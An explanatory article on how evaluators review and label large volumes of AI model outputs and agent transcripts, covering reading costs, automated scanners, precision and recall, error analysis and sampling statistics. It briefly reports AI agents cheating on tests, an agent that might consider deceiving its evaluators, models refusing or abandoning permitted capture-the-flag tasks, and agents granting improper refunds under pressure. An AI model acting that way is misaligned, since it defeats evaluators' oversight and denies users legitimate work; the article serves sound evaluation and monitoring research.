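# Human Review and Annotation of Large Volumes of AI Model Outputs

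## What changes when there are too many outputs to read

Human review of AI outputs means reading what an AI system produced and recording judgements about it, such as whether it refused a request, invented a fact or cheated on a test. Companies that build models do this before and after release. Government institutes, academic groups and outside auditors do it too, often to check a developer's account of its own system. One person can review a few dozen short answers in an afternoon, but there are now usually far more to review, and most of the field's methods exist for that reason.

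One output can be a single response, a conversation of many turns, or the whole run of an agent. An agent is a model that works in a loop towards a goal and uses tools such as a code interpreter or a web browser. The full record of a conversation or run is its transcript. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of British and American government institutes and other evaluators, says such records can include the instructions, the model's replies, its written reasoning, its tool calls, what the tools returned, timestamps, token counts and error codes. A reviewer, or annotator, reads the output and records a judgement, called a label, such as "refusal: yes".

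A developer can keep everything its models produce, while outside reviewers depend on what the developer shares. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it evaluated the model. However, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR cautioned readers against treating the result as formal oversight.

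### Why a pass rate is not enough

Most agent benchmarks report a pass rate, the share of tasks whose final result passed a check. People infer from this that the agent has a certain ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that each of these inferences can be wrong without any change in the score. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood the code or copied the fix from the project's version history. A low score may come from a missing tool. A coding agent that fails through a syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the repository.

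METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating attempts. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

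Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons why better benchmarks can't replace reading transcripts. The first, that no designer can foresee every shortcut, is plausible but leaves open how many a careful designer could prevent. The second seems stronger. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as an agent that never considered it, so only the transcript could distinguish them, however good the final check is.

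### The cost of reading

Suppose an evaluation yields 5,000 transcripts and each takes ten minutes to read. One person would need about 833 hours to read them all, or roughly 21 forty-hour weeks. If two people read each transcript to check whether the labels depend on the reader, the total is about 1,667 hours.

Ten minutes is a realistic estimate of the time a person needs to check a fairly short agent run. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), people checked 225 runs in which agents answered questions about industrial equipment, taking 8 to 12 minutes for each. The reported total was 37 to 50 person-hours, somewhat more than the 30 to 45 that the minutes per run imply. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20 minutes for a customer-service run from the benchmark τ-bench and 30 for a data-science run from DA-Code, even though its annotators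 only had to judge steps that a model had already flagged as errors. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, it cites an earlier estimate of about two hours per transcript, which is longer than the roughly one hour an experienced engineer would need to do the task.

Review times for long recordings of computer use are in the same range. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), a vendor reported 1.70 hours of first-level review for each of 850 recordings, which were made by people rather than agents. A second stage took another 1.20 hours per recording, and checking the mistake categories took 0.25, so review alone came to about 2,678 hours in total. The table below scales the single-pass times to 5,000 items.

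| Material | Time per item | Time for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial agent runs (Badave and colleagues) | 8–12 minutes | 667–1,000 hours |
| τ-bench, flagged steps only (Pisupati and colleagues) | 20 minutes | 1,667 hours |
| DA-Code, flagged steps only (Pisupati and colleagues) | 30 minutes | 2,500 hours |
| Computer-use recordings, first review (*AgentHorizon*) | 1.70 hours | 8,500 hours |
| SWE-bench (estimate cited by Pisupati and colleagues) | about 2 hours | about 10,000 hours |

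The number of items is therefore a poor measure of the work unless you also know how long each one takes to read. Five thousand one-line answers at ten seconds each take about 14 hours, so one person could read them all.

### Three ways of working

At the smallest volumes, one person reads every output, so no one has to infer anything about unread ones. The 225 industrial runs, at about a working week in total, are near the upper end of this range. The weakness is that the reader can work without writing the definitions down, and they may change between the first output and the two-hundredth without anyone noticing.

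When there are too many outputs for one person to read, a team labels a sample by written rules, usually a codebook with definitions and examples. The annotators have to understand each label the same way, and any statement about the unread outputs depends on how the team drew the sample. The benchmark *LongRCA Bench* (2026) gives a sense of the labour involved, although its team labelled a whole dataset rather than a sample. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students examined failed agent runs and recorded which role in the agent system was responsible and at which step the failure began. They practised on 100 runs, then worked at full scale under the same definition and decision rules, and delivered 1,343 usable submissions on 1,041 runs. Where more than one person had labelled a run, pairs of annotators named the same step only 40.3% of the time. The team could measure this disagreement,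 which remained despite the written rules, because some runs had several annotators.

Some projects extend this arrangement by having a model annotate first. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps, which its team considered too expensive to label by hand from scratch. The model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each run in full and made the final decision on every label. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failed web-search agents, the same model proposed where errors might be, and one of four annotators verified, moved or discarded each proposal. Those runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

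A draft saves searching time, but it can also anchor the reader, who may accept a plausible label they would not have chosen themselves. Badave and colleagues guarded against this by instructing reviewers to reach their own judgement before looking at the model's. Even with drafts, the work grows with the number of runs if people have to go through every one.

At larger volumes, machines label all the outputs and people check some of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the institute's automated safety evaluations produce thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, and its case study covered 6,390. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that manual review at such volumes can take prohibitively long, while spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. For example, if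 5 transcripts in 5,000 contain cheating and someone reads 100 at random, the chance of seeing none of the five is about 90%.

When there are too many outputs for people to read, a scanner goes through all of them. The scanner is an automated method, which may be anything from a keyword search to a language model. Reviewers then work on finding out how often the scanner is wrong instead of labelling the outputs, though they do not always have time to do this thoroughly. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged during an attack on the company Hugging Face. The researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

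### Finding cases and estimating how common they are

How much error is acceptable in a scanner depends on the purpose of the review. Kirgis and colleagues' first principle is that the purpose of an analysis determines its burden of proof.

Their example of finding is an evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. One confirmed transcript may be enough to answer the question. Deletions will be rare, so people can check the flagged transcripts by hand and throw out the false alarms. Missing a deletion is much worse than spending a few minutes reading a false alarm, because nobody will look at the missed transcript again. The evaluator should therefore design the procedure to miss as little as possible and tolerate the extra flags. CAISI worked this way when it searched its old evaluations for cheating. It first used deliberately "overzealous" model reviewers,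 which were told, for instance, to flag any internet search, and then narrowed down the results by hand.

Estimating is a different task. To report that 3% of conversations contain bad medical advice, or that one model gives it more often than another, a researcher normally uses the scanner's labels as a whole, without correcting each one. Misses lower the count and false alarms raise it, so both error rates matter. Kirgis and colleagues warn that ignoring either rate can bias the estimate behind a causal claim, such as the claim that a certain habit makes an agent fail.

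Estimating how often a behavior occurs and finding individual cases of it cannot substitute for each other. Dubois and colleagues caution against basing general claims on anecdotes, and would use striking examples to communicate a finding, not to establish it. Conversely, even if an estimate for 5,000 runs is accurate to within one percentage point, those runs could include fifty database deletions that no one has seen.

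### Prevalence, precision, recall and specificity

To measure a scanner's errors, evaluators compare its labels with reference labels, which they take as correct. These usually come from people. Badave and colleagues published a complete comparison in which a language model judge and a human reviewer each decided whether a run contained a hallucination. The team defined hallucination broadly, as a thought or action that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support. Both labels exist for 224 of the 225 runs.

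| | Reviewer: hallucination | Reviewer: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 141 | 36 | 177 |
| Judge did not flag | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 71 | 224 |

With the reviewers' labels as reference, four measures follow.

- Prevalence is the share of all outputs that have the property: 153 / 224 = 68.3%.
- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that really have it: 141 / 177 = 79.7%.
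- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of outputs with the property that the scanner flagged: 141 / 153 = 92.2%.
- Specificity is the share of outputs without the property that the scanner correctly left alone: 35 / 71 = 49.3%. One minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 50.7%.

For finding cases this judge is fairly good, since it missed 12 of 153. For estimating, it is poor. It flagged 177 of 224 runs, or 79.0%, where the reviewers found 68.3%. The general relation is

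share flagged = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

which gives 0.922 × 0.683 + 0.507 × 0.317 = 0.790. The count would come out right only if misses and false alarms happened to cancel, and here there were three times as many false alarms.

Precision needs particular care because it changes with prevalence even when the scanner's behaviour stays the same. With the same recall and specificity, a judge scanning 5,000 transcripts of which 50 (1%) have the property would catch 46 of the 50 but would also flag about 2,510 of the 4,950 others, so its precision would fall to 1.8%. People would have to read about 2,556 transcripts, which would take 426 hours at ten minutes each. Checking flags by hand, as in the database example, is therefore easy only when the event is both rare and seldom confused with something else by the scanner. A deletion command is probably distinctive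 enough, but a vaguer property, such as a misleading tone, may not be.

With a specificity of 99% and the same recall, the scanner would be much better for finding real cases. It would flag about 96 transcripts, which would take 16 hours to read, and 46 of them would be real cases. But it would flag 1.9% of all transcripts, nearly double the true prevalence, so its count would still need correction.

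All four measures also depend on who supplied the reference labels. Kirgis and colleagues manually reviewed 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and judged 25 defective. A team at Amazon had independently reviewed the same tasks and judged 24 defective, and the two teams agreed on 41 of the 50. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was used to scan for defective tasks, its recall was 96% against Kirgis and colleagues' labels and works out to 100% against Amazon's.

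A comparison may fill only part of the table. The annotators in *Counsel* read only runs in which a judge had flagged at least one error, which kept the work manageable. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours precision over recall. It shows how many flags were correct, but not how many errors went unflagged. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators whose scanner reports only detections to also read a sample of what it left unflagged.

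## Reading a first batch by hand and naming the failures

Evaluators must decide what a scanner should look for before they can measure its precision or recall. This is hard to do well at the start because they do not yet know how the system fails. A person therefore reads a first batch of transcripts, writes down what goes wrong, and turns the notes into a list of named failure types. Developers of AI products often call this error analysis.

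### From free notes to a list of failures

The method comes from qualitative research, which social scientists use to study interviews, field notes and other non-numerical material. In 1967 the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out grounded theory, in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand. Attaching short labels to passages of text is called "coding". Husain and Shankar (2025, revised September 2026) adapted the method to transcripts of AI systems in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*.

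The reader first gathers transcripts that represent how people use the system. Husain and Shankar suggest about 100, which a coding agent can pick to cover different users and tasks. A team with no users yet can invent requests and run them through its system, but it cannot use the results to estimate how common a failure will be in real use.

The next step is open coding, in which the reader goes through the transcripts and writes a free-form note on anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. A guide in Lenny's Newsletter also recommends marking each transcript as a pass or fail, and noting for each pass why the system met the user's main need. The notes should include problems that are not the model's fault. For example, if a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reader notes this even if the agent had no way to fetch one.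 Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals* recommends leaving the causes for later, because people then write better notes and get through more transcripts.

One early mistake in a long transcript can produce many later ones. An agent that opens the wrong booking may then quote the wrong price and refund the wrong amount. Husain and Shankar therefore advise beginners to note only the first failure in each transcript, although a reader with more time can record every independent failure. Noting only the first undercounts failures that usually happen late in a run, because an earlier failure will often come before them.

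In axial coding, the reader sorts the notes into groups and names each group. Suppose the notes on an airline agent include "said the refund had gone through before the tool replied" and "confirmed the new seat, but the booking shows the old one". Both could go under "reports an action that has not happened", while a note that the agent asked three times for the booking number belongs in another group. In grounded theory, axial coding also means working out how the categories relate. Husain and Shankar use the term mainly for the sorting, after which they count the notes in each group.

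Once a person has written notes on 30 to 50 transcripts, a model can propose ways to group the notes, but someone has to check the groups. *AI Evals* gives the example of a model that puts "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as "login issues". A team that accepted this group would not know what to fix, because it combines a stability problem with a speed problem.

The reader stops when new transcripts no longer reveal new failure types or change the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this theoretical saturation. Notes from Husain and Shankar's course, *Standout Ideas from Lesson 2 of the AI Evals Course* (2025), suggest reading at least 100 transcripts and warn that 10 to 15 will not be enough. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) keeps the figure of 100 but divides the work between a person and an agent. The person annotates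 at least the first 30 alone, because an agent's early guesses could bias their judgement. The agent then searches the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts, rejects or corrects each suggestion. Reading continues past 100 for as long as the reader is still learning from it.

These figures are rules of thumb, but arithmetic supports their rough sizes. If a failure affects 10% of transcripts, someone who reads 12 random ones has a 28% chance of missing it, and someone who reads 100 will almost certainly see it. If it affects 1%, someone who reads 100 still has a 37% chance of missing it. Saturation is therefore decent evidence that the list includes the common failures, but weak evidence about rare ones. It is even weaker when an agent chooses the transcripts, because an agent searching for failures like those already described will tend to miss new kinds. *AI Evals* recommends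 keeping some random transcripts in every batch for this reason.

### Choosing transcripts for discovery

A reader looking for failures can choose which outputs to read rather than sample them at random. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading both passed and failed runs, runs that only just passed or failed, tasks on which the same model's results varied a lot between attempts, and cases in which a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. In agent evaluations, a run that reached a token or message limit may have had broken tools or a badly designed task. If an agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps, it may have found an unintended shortcut.

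A first batch should contain a larger share of rare but important material than the full dataset does. If mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations, for example, a random batch of 40 would contain about two, so Dubois and colleagues would deliberately pick more. They would read some transcripts in full but only the start and end of others, which covers more transcripts in the same time. Reading about five turns on either side of a particular moment of interest can be more useful than reading the whole transcript. Reading only the start and end can miss a failure in the middle of a transcript that begins and finishes normally.

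Every signal favours some failures over others. *AI Evals* points out that negative user feedback misses problems users do not report, and that a classifier favours problems it can already detect. Extreme values, such as very slow responses, may have nothing to do with quality. *AI Evals* recommends exploring broadly at the start and making more targeted choices later.

Counts from a deliberately chosen sample describe only that sample. For example, if 500 of 5,000 runs failed, a reader might pick 50 failed and 50 passed runs and note where a tool was missing. Failed runs would then make up half the sample but only a tenth of all runs, so the share of sampled runs with a missing tool may not match the share across all 5,000.

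| | All runs | Runs read | Missing tool, among those read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 500 | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Passed | 4,500 | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 | 22 (22%) |

The tool was missing in 22% of the runs read. If the rates within the failed and passed groups held across all 5,000 runs, it would be missing in about 200 failed runs and 180 passed ones, or 7.6% of the total. The reader can make this correction only if they know the size of both groups and drew runs at random within each. It would be impossible if they had picked the strangest-looking runs. Counts from hand-picked runs can still help a team decide what to look at next, but a claim about all the outputs needs a random sample.

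### Standards that change during the reading

Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as a failure. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turned a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks. A language model had picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes to grade results with a thumbs up or down and settle on a set of checks they liked.

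Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, began with the rule that every entity had to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most entities. Another wondered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike". Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs but had to start grading to find out what those criteria were. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades.

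Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and any change of model or prompt produces new outputs. This is plausible, but the study could not test it. The sessions were too short for many rounds of revision, and all nine participants were experienced developers.

If criteria drift, a detailed rubric written before reading any outputs is of little use. *AI Evals* warns that reviewers with a checklist can overlook whatever is not on it. For example, a support agent may pass every refund request to a human, as the policy requires, and reviewers will only notice how much this frustrates customers if they read some of the conversations. Drift also means that early labels may follow a different standard from later ones. *Who Validates the Validators?* compares this to teachers adjusting their marking scheme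 as they see more of the class's work, and suggests that reviewers reassess earlier outputs after changing a criterion.

A reviewer's later standard is not always better than the earlier one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers over successive rounds became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. They merged separate criteria by intuition and tended to judge an answer's credibility by how many sources it cited rather than by whether those sources were genuine or relevant.

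*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to measure how a rater's standards change. Participants rated research ideas in two waves, and some control ideas appeared in both. For each person, the researchers subtracted the change in the control ratings from the second-wave ratings of the other ideas. If someone gave the controls 6 in the first wave and 5 in the second, they had become one point stricter, so the correction added a point to their other second-wave ratings. A reviewer of transcripts could check for similar drift by mixing a few early ones back in near the end.

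*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a scoring tool called Attune, accepts that criteria should come from the outputs but argues that finding them is not enough for scoring. Reviewers also have to compare groups of outputs to see what those with the same score have in common and what separates one score from the next. The resulting rules must cover every output, including those that are hard to score. A list of failure types from a first reading usually falls well short of that, so it works better as a starting point for a codebook.

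### The 6,390 cybersecurity transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute combined a first reading with counts over a large set of transcripts. It ran nine models ten times each on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string of text called the flag. This produced 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two developers, which the institute called A and B, and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. Agents had unlimited guesses, and an attempt ended when the agent found the flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens.

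Models appeared to be improving steadily, judging by their pass rates. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024. The institute then used three approaches to find out what explained these results.

Institute staff read a selection of failed transcripts from ten tasks, looking especially for bugs and for signs that the setup was limiting a model's performance. Models B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright or triggered warnings about the developer's usage policy. A1, B2 and B3 made an attempt and then gave up, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. The institute called these "eventual soft refusals". Other failures were particular to one or two models. A4 kept switching between approaches, B1 repeated the same tool calls, and B2 and B3 became long-winded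 and incoherent.

The institute next used ordinary programs to measure the length and make-up of the transcripts. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and those under 100 tended to be successes. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which B4 usually entered into the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

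The measurements also supported the finding about soft refusals. The median comment from A1, B2 and B3 was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models. On ten tasks that no model solved, these long comments became more frequent as the run went on and tended to appear where tool calls stopped. The institute also found a possible problem with its setup, because Developer A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode even though it was set to "high".

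Keyword searches found a stock refusal phrase in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and a usage-policy flag in 31% of B5's. To find statements whose wording varied, the institute used GPT-4.1 to check each agent message separately for a given statement or its equivalent. In B1, B2 and B3, between 20% and 60% of messages said that the task could not be solved with the information provided, asked for more information or told the user what to do. A scan run for fun confirmed a hunch that A1 used idiomatic or emotional language, which appeared in about 30% of its messages. Scanning ten failed transcripts from each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement.

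B4's refusals are the best-supported finding, because reading, transcript length and a keyword search all provide evidence of them. They also matter most for the score. B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so the institute could not tell from the pass rate whether B4 could solve those tasks. B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but the institute did not rerun the evaluation to check.

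The figures for soft refusals are less certain because they come from a subset of the transcripts and the institute only spot-checked the scanner's answers. The institute also says that its manual review needed a tighter protocol, with a fixed list of features to record and a sampling procedure that could bound how common each one was. Keyword searches can also miss refusals. Dubois and colleagues searched another set of cybersecurity runs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few cases, but some transcripts contained clear refusals without any obvious keyword.

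### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

In the institute's study, models failed tasks that they had not really attempted. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could also fail because the task was wrong. τ-Bench Airline has an agent act as an airline's customer-service worker, who must talk to a simulated customer, look up and change bookings, and follow a written policy. The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

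The reported measure was pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent would solve in all of five attempts. For a task with *n* attempts and *c* successes, the estimate is

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(c, 5) is the number of ways to choose five of the *c* successes. The score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts gets 126 / 252, or 0.5, for that task, so the measure punishes even occasional failures.

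The team first selected tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded across all agents, and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. From these they developed a rubric for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The first check is whether the agent kept to the written policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions. If it did, the next is whether the answer key contradicts the policy or the database, or whether the instructions allow several readings and the key accepts only one. Two language models applied the rubric, and then the researchers checked every task by hand.

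They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the expected actions did not fit the policy. For example, the answer key required a cancellation when the customer had no qualifying reason. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin. Removing the faulty tasks raised average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

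The average rose mainly because the number of tasks was halved, since 20.8% of 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks and 40.0% of 25 is 10. Nearly all of the agents' consistent successes were therefore already on the sound tasks, as one would expect if the faulty tasks were close to impossible to pass reliably. However, removing tasks that almost every agent fails raises an average whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the rise alone does not prove the faults. The evidence for them comes from reading each task and from Amazon's separate review, which largely agreed.

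Kirgis and colleagues then looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The researchers conclude that some models would probably fail catastrophically with real customers who behave this way. Thirteen tasks labelled by a language model are weak evidence for such a strong prediction, but they do show that models with similar scores can differ in ways that would matter to an airline.

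### Objections to reading transcripts

The team found τ-Bench's faults by looking at what the agents had done, when the benchmark was already in use. The faults were ordinary mistakes, and with correct answer keys and clear instructions nobody would have needed the transcripts to explain the low scores. The result could therefore be taken as an argument for building better benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but they expect unforeseen shortcuts to become a bigger problem as tasks grow longer and success becomes more ambiguous.

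Another objection is that only outcomes matter. If an agent succeeds by an unexpected route, that also shows ability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate the method. Separate tests could cover safety or serious mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether a success would survive a small change in the tools, the environment or the model. For example, an agent that copied its fix from a project's version history couldn't do that in a project where no one had fixed the bug yet. This reply is strong when people use a score to predict something, but weaker when the user wants the outcome itself and someone can check it fully each time.

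An evaluator with a fixed budget could spend it on more tasks or more attempts instead of on reading. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs. They do not measure this, but it seems right in both studies. More attempts at the same tasks would have given a more precise estimate of B4's pass rate but still counted the refusals as failures, and more runs of τ-Bench would have repeated the same 25 faults.

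## Choosing which outputs to label: samples and what they can prove

A first reading shows how a system fails but not how often, because the reader picked the transcripts. To estimate the failure rate, evaluators select outputs at random. In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. The evaluator numbers all the outputs, has a computer choose, say, 400 of the numbers at random, and labels the matching outputs. The evaluator has to label even the very long ones, because replacing them with shorter ones would bias the estimate if long outputs fail more often.

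### The margin of error

Suppose 20 of the 400 outputs fail, which is 5%. Another random 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such figures typically vary. For a share *p* among *n* labelled outputs it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

which here comes to 1.09 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it next to every evaluation score. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval, in this case 5% ± 2.1 points, or 2.9% to 7.1%. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

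The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Turned round, the formula gives the number of labels needed for a margin *e*:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

A common choice is to use *p* = 0.5, the worst case, and a margin of 5 points, which gives a sample size of 384. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a study of badly written code that calls language models, used this figure and labelled 381 files, since labelling its whole collection line by line would have taken well over 5,000 hours. A sample of 384 gives only a rough estimate of how often rare failures occur. At a true rate of 5%, the margin would be 2.2 points, nearly half the rate itself, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,825 labels.

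The number of unlabelled outputs hardly affects the margin of error. If the 400 came from a population of 5,000, the evaluator can multiply the standard error by √(1 − 400/5,000), which only reduces the margin from 2.14 to 2.05 points. If they came from five million, the margin stays at 2.14. These margins assume that the evaluator fixed the sample size beforehand. An evaluator who wants to stop labelling as soon as the interval looks narrow enough needs a different kind of interval, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

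### Intervals for small counts

The ± formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the shares found in large samples follow a bell curve around the true rate, but the fit is poor when there are few failures. If no output fails, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies certainty that the failure never happens. With one to three failures in a sample of 50 or more, the lower end of the interval falls below zero.

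In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how much this matters. They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 outputs, the supposed 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained it 92.5% of the time, averaged over all success rates. They do worse when the true rate is near 0 or 1. For a true failure rate of 5%, direct calculation gives about 88%.

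The Wilson interval does better because it includes every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate and not from the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or the chance of a count at least as low, would be less than 2.5%.

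| Failures | ± formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% |
| 20 of 400 | 2.9% to 7.1% | 3.3% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 7.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. An auditor who would rather claim too little than too much could reasonably choose the exact interval, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. With thousands of outputs and a rate that isn't close to 0% or 100%, all the methods give nearly the same interval, so there is little reason to use the ± formula except for quick mental arithmetic.

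### Behaviour that never appears in the sample

Suppose reviewers label *n* random outputs and find no case of some behaviour. If a share *p* of all outputs shows it, each random output lacks it with probability 1 − p, and all *n* lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 outputs without a case, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Software that reports a two-sided exact interval gives an upper limit of 1.2% for the same data, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

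The same probability tells evaluators how likely they are to catch a rare behaviour at all.

| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 300 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

Reviewing 3,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. Somewhat fewer transcripts are needed when the sample is a large share of the population. If there are only 5,000 transcripts and five contain the behaviour, reviewing about 2,250 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, which is still nearly half of them. Random sampling therefore works well for showing that a behaviour is uncommon, but it is a very slow way to find examples.

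Medical researchers have used the rule for decades to interpret drug trials in which nobody suffered a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same caution applies to reviewing AI outputs, because the rule assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

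The bound also applies only to the group the evaluator sampled. Drug-safety specialists calculate it separately for age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations concern mental health and reviewers find no harmful advice in 600 random conversations. The rate of harmful advice across all conversations is then below 0.5%. But only about 30 of the 600 concerned mental health, so the rate within that group could be as high as 10%.

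### Sampling each group separately

An evaluator who needs to know about a small group of outputs can draw a separate sample from it. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the outputs into groups called strata, draws a random sample from each, and combines the results, weighting each group by its true size.

An evaluator has 10,000 conversations, of which 500 concern mental health. The evaluator samples 200 of those 500 and 200 of the other 9,500. Reviewers find 20 failures in the mental health sample and 4 in the other.

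| | All conversations | Labelled | Failures | Rate | Each labelled one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 500 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Other | 9,500 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 47.5 |

Dividing 24 failures by 400 labels gives 6%, which is too high because, as in the missing-tool example, the smaller group is overrepresented. The weighted rate is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%

Weighting the failures by the last column gives the same answer, 20 × 2.5 + 4 × 47.5 = 240 failures in 10,000 conversations. If the evaluator had sampled both groups at the same rate, every conversation would have had the same weight and the unweighted figure would have been right. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which had a person check an automated analysis of research papers, sampled two databases at the same rate. Its audit sample had 1,000 of the full 19,405 records, so each sampled record stood for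 about 19.4.

The margin for a stratified estimate comes from adding up the uncertainty in each group. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance, which is the square of the standard error, as

Σ W² × (1 − n/N) × S² / n

where, for each stratum, *W* is its share of all outputs, *N* its size, *n* the number labelled and *S* the standard deviation of the labels. For a yes-or-no label, *S* is about √(p(1 − p)). In the example, the overall rate is 2.4% ± 1.8 points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the "other" group, where the estimate depends on just four failures.

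A simple random sample of 400 would have had a smaller overall margin of error, about 1.5 points, but it would have contained only about 20 mental health conversations. The margin for that group would have been about 13 points instead of 3.2. Oversampling therefore makes sense when the evaluator has to report on the small group, but if only the overall rate matters, a simple random sample is better because it estimates that rate somewhat more precisely.

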